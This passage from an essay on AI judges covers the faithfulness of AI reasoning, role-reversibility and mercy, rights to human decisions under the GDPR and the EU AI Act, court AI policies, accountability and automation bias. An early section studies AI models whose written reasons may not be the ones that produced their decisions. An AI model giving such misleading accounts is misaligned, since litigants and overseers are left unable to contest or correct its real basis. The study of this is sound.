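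The low figure for precedents is not worrying in itself, because a good lawyer would not need the case's name either if the rest of the text made the right answer clear. The last row is more troubling, because a judge who applied the law correctly would have changed every verdict. Still, for every model tested on both, changing the human rights article altered more verdicts than rewording the question did. The law therefore seems to have affected some verdicts, which counts against the claim that an AI's decision can never rest on a rule. But each comparison used 30 cases or fewer, and the models were much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

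Stronger models do well on a related task. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain why a fixed set of rules had denied various requests. In one case, the rules barred a family from public housing because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. A small model mentioned only the assets. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again.

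In 92 to 99 percent of denials with several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough of the reasons for the applicant to be able to change the outcome. The weakest model did so in 23 percent. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct hardly helped to distinguish the useful explanations from the useless ones. Volokh's panel might have the same trouble if it only asked whether an opinion's reasons were good. However, because the rules had already determined the decisions, these results show that strong models can explain a known decision procedure, not that they can explain their own decisions.

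AI reasoning doesn't seem to be inherently unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. On other questions, the model may reach an answer early and then keep writing. An AI's reasons could therefore be more trustworthy in a complicated case than in a simple one. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes accordingly. Developers can use such tests to train models to give more faithful reasoning.

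Human judges do not always give their real reasons either. Posner and Saran report that none of the 31 federal judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned the sympathy that apparently influenced them. By contrast, they report that GPT-4o's reasons described sympathy as irrelevant, and that sympathy had no significant effect on the model's decisions. Volokh cites experiments in which judges' feelings about litigants affected their decisions in ways the law did not allow. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) mentions research in which rigged dice raised or lowered sentences in cases with identical facts. Afrouzi notes that researchers still dispute the popular claim that judges are harsher before lunch.

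Volokh concludes that AI and human judges are alike in this respect, since people often cannot tell why they reached a judgment and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. Afrouzi answers that if humans never decided for reasons, this would discredit human courts without helping AI. He is right about that extreme claim, but if humans and AI both sometimes give unfaithful reasons, it matters which does so more often. We cannot compare the rates from these experiments, because the studies of models check individual explanations, while the war-crimes experiment detected sympathy's influence only by comparing groups of judges.

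Volokh would still condemn a judge who chose a result to win re-election, however persuasive the opinion. He thinks an AI can be neither sincere nor insincere, because it has no real views. The evicted tenant's complaint does not depend on sincerity, though. If her name decided the case, the judgment misled her about what to appeal against, whether its author was lying, mistaken about their own motives, or a machine with no views. Volokh's bias test could reveal this fault by giving the AI her case again under another name, but a panel that read only the opinion would miss it.

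## Whether people have a right to a human decision

Suppose an AI judge has a valid appointment, decides cases for legal reasons, states those reasons truthfully and makes fewer mistakes than the judges it replaced. A defendant could not point to any fault in the AI's work, but two law professors think there would still be a good reason to insist on a human, because a judge should be someone who could have been the defendant.

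### Judges who could stand in the dock

The usual argument for keeping people involved is that they catch errors machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this argument to "wear thin" as the technology improves, so they base theirs on democratic equality. They argue that decisions in a democracy should be role-reversible, meaning that the people who make decisions about others are themselves vulnerable to such decisions, so the two sides could always change places.

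Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a stranger of assault could face the same charge next year, before a jury of other strangers. This gives them a motive to be careful, but the two scholars also argue that when jurors can see themselves in the defendant's place, a verdict is something citizens do to one another as equals, and so a part of governing themselves. They consider this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim that juries came about because of it.

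Nobody can send an AI judge to prison, and according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a robot could not experience punishment as a human does. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. They object to any judge, human or machine, who cannot be judged in turn, and greater accuracy would not answer that objection.

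Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a reason to keep some judgment human even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. Other reasons could outweigh it. If human judges wrongly convict 200 people a year and an AI would wrongly convict 100, keeping the human judges means 100 more people are wrongly convicted each year, and they might gladly give up a judge who could have been in their place.

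Human judges cannot always change places with the people before them either. In English law, only a woman can commit infanticide, the offence of killing her baby while mentally disturbed by its birth, yet men preside over such trials. An immigration judge can uphold a foreigner's deportation even though, as a citizen, she cannot be deported from her own country.

If role-reversibility required judges to be open to the same charge as the defendant, it would disqualify both of these judges. A looser version requires only that judges live under the same legal system as the parties and could face some charge in some court, which is true of human judges but not of an AI. But the male judge in the infanticide trial has to imagine a situation he could never be in, and being liable to other charges, such as speeding, will not help him do that. If imagination is what matters, an AI should be assessed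 on whether it can understand a defendant's situation rather than on whether it could ever be a defendant.

The looser version does explain what was wrong with colonial courts. Colonial judges ruled on people who could never have sat in judgment on them, which would have been objectionable even if every verdict had been correct. Someone who thinks only output matters has trouble explaining why.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's ideal applies less well to arbitration. A Korean shipbuilder and a Brazilian buyer might ask a retired Swiss professor to settle their dispute in Singapore. He doesn't build or buy ships, and neither company will ever judge him, yet nobody thinks his award is undemocratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that their ideal governs public power in a democracy, while these companies chose their arbitrator. This is reasonable, but it leaves the two scholars with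 no objection to an AI arbitrator that both companies chose.

Schools are another awkward case, because examiners have sat exams themselves but will never be marked by their own candidates. If having once been in the candidate's position is enough, human examiners meet the ideal, though in a weaker sense than jurors do.

### Could an AI serve the same ends?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who devised the syntax monster, replies to this argument in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023). He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when the judges are human, but he regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and he thinks AI judges might achieve those ends in some other way. Similarly, lorry drivers must take breaks because tired drivers cause accidents, so a driverless lorry that never took a break would not defeat the rule's purpose.

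The strength of the reply depends on the list of ends. One plausible end is to stop judges from exploiting others, since judges who were immune from the law could make it harsh for everyone else. An AI has no property or liberty of its own to protect, but its maker does, so an AI judge would serve this end only if somebody kept the maker in check. Another plausible end is restraint, since people who may face a rule themselves have a reason to apply it in a way they could tolerate. Legislators who live under the criminal law could build similar restraint into an AI's instructions.

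Equality is harder to achieve by other means. With an AI judge, no citizen in the courtroom has authority over another, because all are equally subject to the machine. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could count this as equality. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that citizens no longer govern themselves when they are all subject to something that is never subject to them. If having people judge one another is itself the goal, no machine can achieve it. The dispute therefore depends on whether being judged by fellow citizens is valuable in itself, and neither side can prove its answer to someone who isn't already inclined to accept it.

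### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes justice, which gives people what they deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. Suppose a thief deserves six months in prison, but the judge imposes three because the thief's mother is dying. If the law then halved the sentence of every thief with a dying mother, those thieves could claim the reduction as something they deserved, and it would become part of justice. On this reasoning, a program that followed rules about mercy would only produce more detailed justice.

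A language model does not need a rule of this kind. It can read the thief's letter and propose three months although nothing in the law requires that sentence, and Volokh would let evaluators decide whether its judgments are as compassionate as a human's. To deny that this is mercy, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have to define mercy partly by what goes on inside the person who shows it. They draw on the Roman philosopher Seneca, who described clemency as restraint in someone with the power to take revenge. By that description, an AI with no wish to punish cannot show clemency, because it has nothing to restrain.

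The thief serves three months whether a human or an AI sentences him. With the AI, though, nobody chose to spare him, and some people would mind this a great deal. That loss is real, but smaller than the phrase "impossible to automate" suggests. The law school's summary of the 2026 lecture says more cautiously that mercy will be "far harder to automate", and that the lecture considers how humans and machines should share responsibility.

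Mercy can also be unfair to the people who don't receive it. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, which may be seen as compassion or favouritism. The discretion to show mercy to people who do not deserve it also lets a judge reserve it for those she likes.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor basis for a right. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may well have a right to ask someone who can grant one. Still, a human with the power to reduce sentences imposed by an AI would satisfy that right, much as a president can pardon people the courts have convicted. The argument from mercy therefore supports human control over punishment better than it supports human verdicts. It has little bearing on a contract dispute, where any mercy to one side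 is a loss to the other.

### When people come to prefer rules

The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman use the term equitable justice for discretionary moral judgment, which includes mercy. They contrast it with codified justice, which favours standardisation over discretion. For example, a judge practising equitable justice asks why a tenant fell behind with the rent, whereas under codified justice two months' arrears might mean eviction whatever the reason.

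Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI judges will change which of these kinds of justice people value. AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, which makes codified justice more attractive. A public that values standardisation is, in turn, readier to accept AI. If an AI took over rent cases and gave every tenant with the same arrears the same answer within a day, a human judge who spared one tenant and evicted the next would begin to look arbitrary. The legislature might then replace the word "reasonable" in the housing statute with a number, which would make the statute even easier for the AI to apply. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest change in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where many people now consider discretion paramount.

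Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on whatever can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself. Such a decision might give too much weight to a tenant's months of arrears and too little to her reasons for missing payments, which are harder to count. Language models weaken this argument because they can read her explanation as well as her bank statement, but a court that wants quick and uniform results may not ask them to.

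If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, premise 2 has another problem. Blind evaluation measures quality by the evaluators' standards, which AI may be changing. Suppose a panel of lawyers prefers human judgments today, and a panel with ten years' experience of AI courts prefers the AI's. The votes alone would not show whether the AI had improved or the lawyers had learned to want what it provides.

A change in values can be an improvement, though. Huq gives the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he calls a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court let judges depart from them in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. A prisoner serving extra months because of the judge he happened to get has good reason to prefer codified justice. The example also shows that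 the move towards rules began long before language models.

Re and Solow-Niederman also warn that AI could make the law harder to understand and leave people alienated and disillusioned. One possible response is to divide the work between human and AI judges, but they see difficulties in that too. They put more hope in governments shaping the market for AI justice. Their forecast concerns what people will think after years of living with AI judges, so surveys of current opinion cannot confirm it.

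### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and concludes that none supports a general right. He first defines the right. People choose a machine's design, goals and training data, so if any human influence were enough, every machine decision would already count as a human one. He therefore takes the right to mean that a human looks at the particular case after the machine has dealt with it.

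Catherine Taylor's case shows why people might want a right to a human decision. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that this is troubling but doubts that a right to human review is the remedy. Reviewers also make mistakes, and people who were rightly refused will appeal too.

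Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 50 appeal, and so do 170 people whom it rightly refused. A human reviewer who decides 80 percent of appeals correctly will approve 24 of the 30 but also 34 of the 170, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 60. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* applies Huq's argument to schools: if mostly wealthy parents object to low grades that their children deserved, human reviewers may wrongly raise those grades.

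But the total combines wrong refusals with wrong approvals. In the housing example, wrong refusals fall from 50 to 26. If leaving a family without a home is much worse than housing one that does not quite qualify, the review is worth having even though it adds mistakes overall. Huq replies that wrongly granting a benefit to one person may deprive a needier person of it. The case for review therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. It is strongest for criminal convictions, since most legal systems treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

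Huq does not think dignity clearly favours humans either. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to have an official judge her in two minutes than to have a machine do it. The state also does not always owe people reasons, since trial judges often rule on objections without giving any. Huq shares the fear that machines will concentrate power in governments and large companies, but he would limit that power directly rather than rely on scattered individuals to appeal.

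Another complaint is that machines judge people by statistics about others. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were green, the friend would see that, but the owner would still guess blue. Convicting a man because nine-tenths of people like him are guilty is like the owner's guess. It also does nothing to deter crime, because he would be convicted whether or not he committed one. Huq replies that machines can use evidence about the individual and that humans often generalise. An AI judge that reads the witness statements in a case relies on statistics about other people no more than a human judge who reads them does.

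Huq proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He would also require due process, privacy and equality. People could complain that the machine was faulty, but not merely that it got their own case wrong. The lodgers in the earlier example, whose valid claims an otherwise accurate AI always rejected, could use this right to have the whole system corrected. It would help Taylor less if the check that flagged her worked well for nearly everyone else.

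These arguments do not defend AI judges. Huq limits his argument to decisions, such as bail and welfare, that the state makes in large numbers and has enough past data on. He excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial. He also thinks machines should not make morally charged judgments, but he presents this as a limit of the technology that better AI might remove. Solove and Matsumi suspect that algorithms may never be ready for the moral and emotional side of decisions about people.

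The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In that general form, it would give people a right to an AI judge once AI judged better than humans. This restates the output argument as a right, and it would not persuade Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who never claimed that humans judge better. Huq comes closest to their position when he discusses the view that a state's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens personally taking part in legal processes. He does not find this view compelling but admits that he may have no complete answer to it.

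### What European law grants

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court order clearly has such effects, and a failed final exam probably does too.

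The article has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's interests. Under the first two, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of the human review. The third exception matters most for courts, because a legislature could use it to license an AI judge. The GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, but a separate EU directive on law enforcement contains a similar rule.

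Much depends on how courts interpret the word "solely". In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left unprotected, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as the decision-maker.

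The ruling could affect decisions that an AI drafts and a human signs. If a judge adopts an AI's draft in nearly every case, a litigant might argue that the draft was the real decision, just as SCHUFA's score was. That argument goes beyond what the Court decided, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies and a judge has a legal duty to decide independently. But under the ruling, a decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human takes the final step.

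The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. It classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. AI that decides school admissions, evaluates what students have learned or monitors exams for cheating is also high-risk. High-risk systems are allowed, but providers must manage risks, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. People significantly affected by a decision can often demand an explanation of the AI's role in it.

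One of the Act's recitals adds that the final decision in court must remain a "human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves. The Act contains no such statement about exam marks, so it protects the role of human judges more firmly than that of human examiners.

As adopted, the Act applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so when courts and schools must comply depends on whether that proposal became law.

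### What courts allow themselves

In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge had violated due process by using ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The judge had quoted the chatbot's answers in the judgment. In ruling T-323, the court found no violation, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching a decision. It held that AI may not replace a human judge and told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines. This test depends on whether a judge reached a decision before consulting AI, which Chubut's highest court refused to investigate.

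In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a computer-generated risk score, but that due process prevents them from making it "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. Huq adds that the constitutional right to a jury presumably prevents a machine from replacing the jury, since it already prevents a judge from doing so.

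In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary said in its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England*). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output, and remain "fully accountable" (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

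The statement is a policy for the senior judges and officials who introduce AI, not an Act of Parliament. The judiciary has run pilots in which AI summarised documents, transcribed hearings and built chronologies, partly to find out how reliable the tools are and how much checking they need. Good results could lead to more such uses. The judiciary will also keep reviewing its approach as the technology develops.

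India's Supreme Court published stricter draft rules for consultation in June 2026. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, quotes the draft as confining AI to "an assistive capacity". AI could schedule hearings, translate and do legal research, but not decide cases, pass sentence, assess eligibility for bail or evaluate a witness's credibility. The draft would ban risk scores, even for the advisory use that Wisconsin permits. No authority could relax these prohibitions in any circumstances.

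| Rule | May an AI make the decision? | What people can demand, or humans must do | Would better output change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under a contract, with explicit consent or if legislation authorises it | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, or the safeguards in the legislation | Not by itself, but it could persuade a legislature to authorise AI |
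| EU AI Act | No outright ban, but a recital reserves final court decisions for humans | Human oversight, and often an explanation | It would help a system meet the accuracy rules but would not remove the need for oversight |
| Colombia, T-323 | No, in court cases | A human judge must decide, and a party can challenge a ruling if AI replaced the judge | No |
| England and Wales, position statement | No | The judge must review, verify and approve every output | Not for decisions, though AI might get more support tasks |
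| India, draft regulations | No | Judges decide, and AI only assists | No |

None of these rules uses accuracy to determine who may decide. Lawmakers and courts have so far rejected premise 4, but that doesn't prove it false. They may be protecting something valuable, or just their own profession. Volokh's supporters might suspect the second motive when judges write the rules about judges.

Such rules can leave people waiting a long time for a decision. India's courts have a backlog of more than 56 million cases, and litigants can wait decades for a hearing. Someone in that queue might prefer an AI's decision this month to a human's in ten years. If the right to a human decision exists for her benefit, she should be able to give it up, at least when the other side agrees. Article 22 lets people do something similar by consenting. Under role-reversibility, she would not have that choice, because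 the principle concerns how citizens in a democracy may judge one another. She would not have it under the Indian draft either, so she would have to keep waiting for a human judge.

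## Who answers for an AI's decision

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one, removed the original from public view and called the errors clerical. The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist.

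Wingate at first declined to explain the errors in his opinion further, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then sent him a letter listing them. Wingate (2025) replied through the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. A New Jersey judge also blamed a faulty opinion on a staff member's use of AI, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. In October 2026 an appeal court cancelled Wingate's later injunction against the law, citing "extraordinarily grave errors", and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction on him.

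The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), breaks accountability into parts. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body entitled to an answer. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In Mississippi no single forum did all of this. Grassley got an explanation but had no power to change the order. The appeal court had that power, but it relied on what Wingate had told Grassley about how the errors arose.

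### Which parts an AI judge leaves empty

| Part | Human judge | AI judge | Who could supply what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The judge | The AI decides, but nobody can call it to account as a person | The officials who chose the system and the company that built it |
| Forum | Appeal courts, disciplinary bodies, the legislature, the public | The same | An added body with the technical skill to examine the system |
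| Explanation | Written reasons, and answers to a disciplinary inquiry | Written reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the decision | The court and the developer, with test results and records of what the AI received |
| Judgment | The decision was wrong, or the judge behaved badly | The decision was wrong, or the system is faulty | Appeal judges for the decision, technical examiners for the system |
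| Consequences | Reversal, reprimand, removal, lost reputation | Reversal, and correction or withdrawal of the system | The state, by paying compensation; the developer, by paying damages or losing the contract; officials, by losing their posts |

Most ways of holding a human judge accountable would also work for an AI. An appeal court can reverse an AI's decision as easily as a human's, and a legislature can withdraw a license. But as far as anyone knows, nobody can make an AI suffer for a bad decision. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of punishment. If a reprimand is meant to prevent the next mistake, correcting the software may work better. But a tenant whom a judge evicted out of spite may also want someone to blame, which correcting the software does not give her.

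The prospect of consequences also affects judges before they decide. A judge who dislikes being reversed has a reason to read the file twice. A developer also has a reputation to protect, but it depends mostly on the system's overall record. If an AI judge decides a million cases well and one badly, its developer can still advertise that record, while a human judge who decided the one case badly has to sign the ruling. A legislature could narrow this difference by making the developer or the court pay for each serious error.

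### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. When an ordinary machine causes harm, we blame the manufacturer if it was defective and the operator if they misused it. Matthias thinks this is fair because those people knew how the machine would behave and could control it. A machine that learns follows rules that no programmer wrote and that may change during use. Its makers and operators can no longer predict or control what it does, so by the usual standard they are not responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

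In one example, an otherwise accurate AI always rejected lodgers' valid claims. No engineer wrote a rule against lodgers, and the officials who bought the system saw only its excellent score.

One reply is that institutions can decide in advance who will pay. The law already makes some people pay for harm they had little control over. An employer, for example, may have to compensate someone an employee injured, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A state that licensed an AI judge could similarly promise to compensate anyone the AI wrongly evicted. Chubut's rule works in much the same way, since it makes the judge who signs a text responsible for all of it, however the judge drafted it.

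This reply solves the problem of compensation but not the problem of blame, since Matthias could still say that nobody had wronged the lodgers. However, he concludes too quickly that if nobody could predict a particular error, nobody is at fault for it. Officials who license a system without testing it on different kinds of claim are careless, even if they could not have guessed that lodgers would suffer. The responsibility gap is also smaller for a fixed version of a model than for the machines that most worried Matthias, which keep learning in use, because a court can test a fixed version before using it to decide anything.

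There has to be a limit to assigning responsibility by rule, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A junior official who has to sign 200 AI decisions a day does not meet this condition. Naming that official settles who is responsible only on paper, and it punishes someone who could not have prevented the error.

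Human judges can also cause injustices for which they are not to blame, as when a conscientious judge believes a convincing liar. We do not usually conclude that such a judge should never have had the job. Matthias's argument therefore counts most against AI judges where a human would have deserved blame for the same decision, for example for prejudice or for ignoring the evidence.

### Judges and lawsuits

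A wronged litigant cannot sue an AI, but in the United States litigants can hardly ever sue a human judge for damages either. In August 2026 a federal court applied this rule to a judge accused of leaving a decision to AI.

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge who was handling his family case. He alleged that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule, without any human thought. Judge Gloria Navarro's opinion in *Phillips v. Parlade*, quoted at length in Volokh's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (Reason, 2026), starts from the rule that judges are immune from suit even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The only exceptions are acts that are not judicial in nature and acts taken "in clear absence of all jurisdiction".

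Phillips invoked both exceptions. He argued that a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge who hands over the whole decision has no jurisdiction to issue it. Navarro rejected the first argument because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute arose from a case before Parlade, and Phillips did not allege that anything had happened outside her chambers. This reasoning did not depend on how Parlade reached the ruling. Navarro rejected the second argument because Phillips cited no authority for it.

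The court assumed that the allegation was true without finding that it was. Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that nothing in the opinion supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. Phillips was also a weak advocate for the argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and he had won none. A better-argued case might at least lead a court to discuss whether total delegation is a judicial act.

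Judicial immunity has limits. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing* (2026) reports that a federal appeal court allowed a 15-year-old to sue Judge Kenneth King, who had livestreamed a mock hearing of her after she fell asleep on a field trip. Together, the two rulings imply that a judge does not have to pay damages for letting a machine decide a real case, but may have to for staging a fake hearing.

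Volokh notes that Phillips could still have appealed Parlade's ruling or complained to the state's disciplinary authorities. The arbitration in Quebec shows that a challenge to the decision itself can succeed where a claim for damages would fail. Human judges are therefore held accountable by means other than lawsuits, and an AI judge that can't be sued does not fall short of them in that respect.

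A legislature would still have to decide whether the AI's developer shares judges' immunity from lawsuits. Judges are usually given immunity so that they can decide cases without fearing the losing party. Software has no such fear, but its developer might adjust it to favour the litigants most likely to sue. Full immunity for the developer would prevent this, but it would also remove one of the few consequences that could replace a judge's reprimand. As a compromise, the state could compensate litigants and then recover the money from any developer that had hidden a known fault.

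### What the losing party needs to know

A losing party can usually find a human judge's legal mistakes in the written judgment. An AI's decision may have faults that its written reasons do not show. For example, the AI might have ruled the other way if the parties' arguments had appeared in the opposite order. To find such a fault, the losing party needs to know which version of the system decided the case, what documents and instructions it received, and how it rules when one detail of the case changes.

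European law gives people some rights to an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, note that the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, while the AI Act right covers systems that help a judge with facts or law. The EU Court of Justice has said that the GDPR right is mainly meant to let people contest decisions. Neither law settles what a good explanation contains, so Metikoš and van Domselaar ask why contesting a decision is valuable.

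On one view, explaining a decision is valuable because it helps correct errors. An economist will then ask whether avoiding those errors is worth the cost of explaining, and may conclude that a parking fine does not deserve an explanation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held instead that people have a right to win when the law is on their side, even if society as a whole would gain from their losing. On both views, an explanation is of little use in an appeal unless it gives the actual reasons for the decision, not just plausible ones.

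On another view, letting a litigant contest a decision is valuable even when it changes nothing, because it treats her as a person who can reason about her own case. A plausible explanation from an AI may be enough for this. Judges' private motives are hidden too, and litigants argue with the reasons judges give, so demanding more of an AI would be a double standard.

Metikoš and van Domselaar think this second view could justify what they call "procedural sedatives", friendly explanations that make people feel respected without correcting the error. They prefer a theory that requires courts to treat litigants as equals, including those without money, time or technical knowledge, and they add a concern for correct results. They conclude that an explanation should address the litigant's own case, accurately reflect how the system works and be understandable to the litigant. ADELE, a pilot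 system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, would not meet these requirements because it can explain only how it works in general.

They accept that a court might have to use a simpler and less accurate model to get such explanations. They hope that litigants who can contest the system effectively will expose errors and so make up for some of the lost accuracy, but they offer no measurements of this. The loss could be very large, since they acknowledge that requiring models simple enough to interpret directly might rule out language models altogether. If the simpler system wrongly evicted 20 more tenants a year, those tenants would get faithful explanations of evictions that a more accurate system would not have ordered.

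A court could avoid much of this burden by giving litigants tests rather than explanations. On request, it would run the case again with a different name, or with the arguments in the other order, and publish both results. That would show whether the detail mattered, and no one would need to understand how the model works. Volokh's worry that parties would experiment until they found winning words is less serious if the court runs the tests itself, and does so only after the decision. Most litigants would still need a lawyer to tell them what to test for.

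### An appeal to the same model

A new hearing like Raymond Lucia's is meant to give the case a fresh look. A second run of an AI judge is in one way fresher than any human, since it has no memory of the first decision and no pride to defend, but it has the same weaknesses as the first run. If the model overlooked a precedent because of how it reads statutes, it will probably overlook it again.

The model might also reach a different decision on the same case for no good reason, as GPT-4o sometimes did when Posner and Saran repeated their war-crimes experiment. A litigant who wins on a second run may have had an error corrected, or may have won by chance.

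An appeal is worth having only if the reviewer is likely to notice what the first decider missed. If an AI made the first decision, a human judge who reads the case file would qualify, and a separately developed model might, if testers had checked that it makes different mistakes. A human judge who relies on a summary from the same AI might not. Relying on a shared tool could weaken appeals even where no AI is licensed, because the trial and appeal judges may both use the same AI research tool.

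### Does human sign-off catch mistakes?

The usual remedy is to have a human adopt each decision, and several laws and policies on judicial AI require this. Wingate blamed his trouble on "a lapse in human oversight". But his chambers had skipped the review, so we can't learn from his case how much a review would catch.

The longest experience comes from risk scores in American criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. A tool that does well on one may do poorly on another. Pretrial scores predict moderately well. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not, the tools score the first higher roughly 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

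Judges with these scores often override them, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. A study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. Overriding is useful only if the judge picks the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance, while the other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

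In other fields the more familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that a 2012 review of 74 papers found the bias "fairly robust" across fields. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in mammography by showing 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

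One likely reason judges ignore machines while radiologists defer to them is the work involved. A judge can disregard a risk score in a second, but someone who rejects a finished judgment has to write another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. If judges behave similarly, which is a guess from other tasks, they will correct drafted judgments less often than risk scores, and less often still as they come to trust the tool. According to the report, the strength of this bias toward accepting AI suggestions also seems to vary with accountability, so a judge who expects to answer for a mistake may check more carefully.

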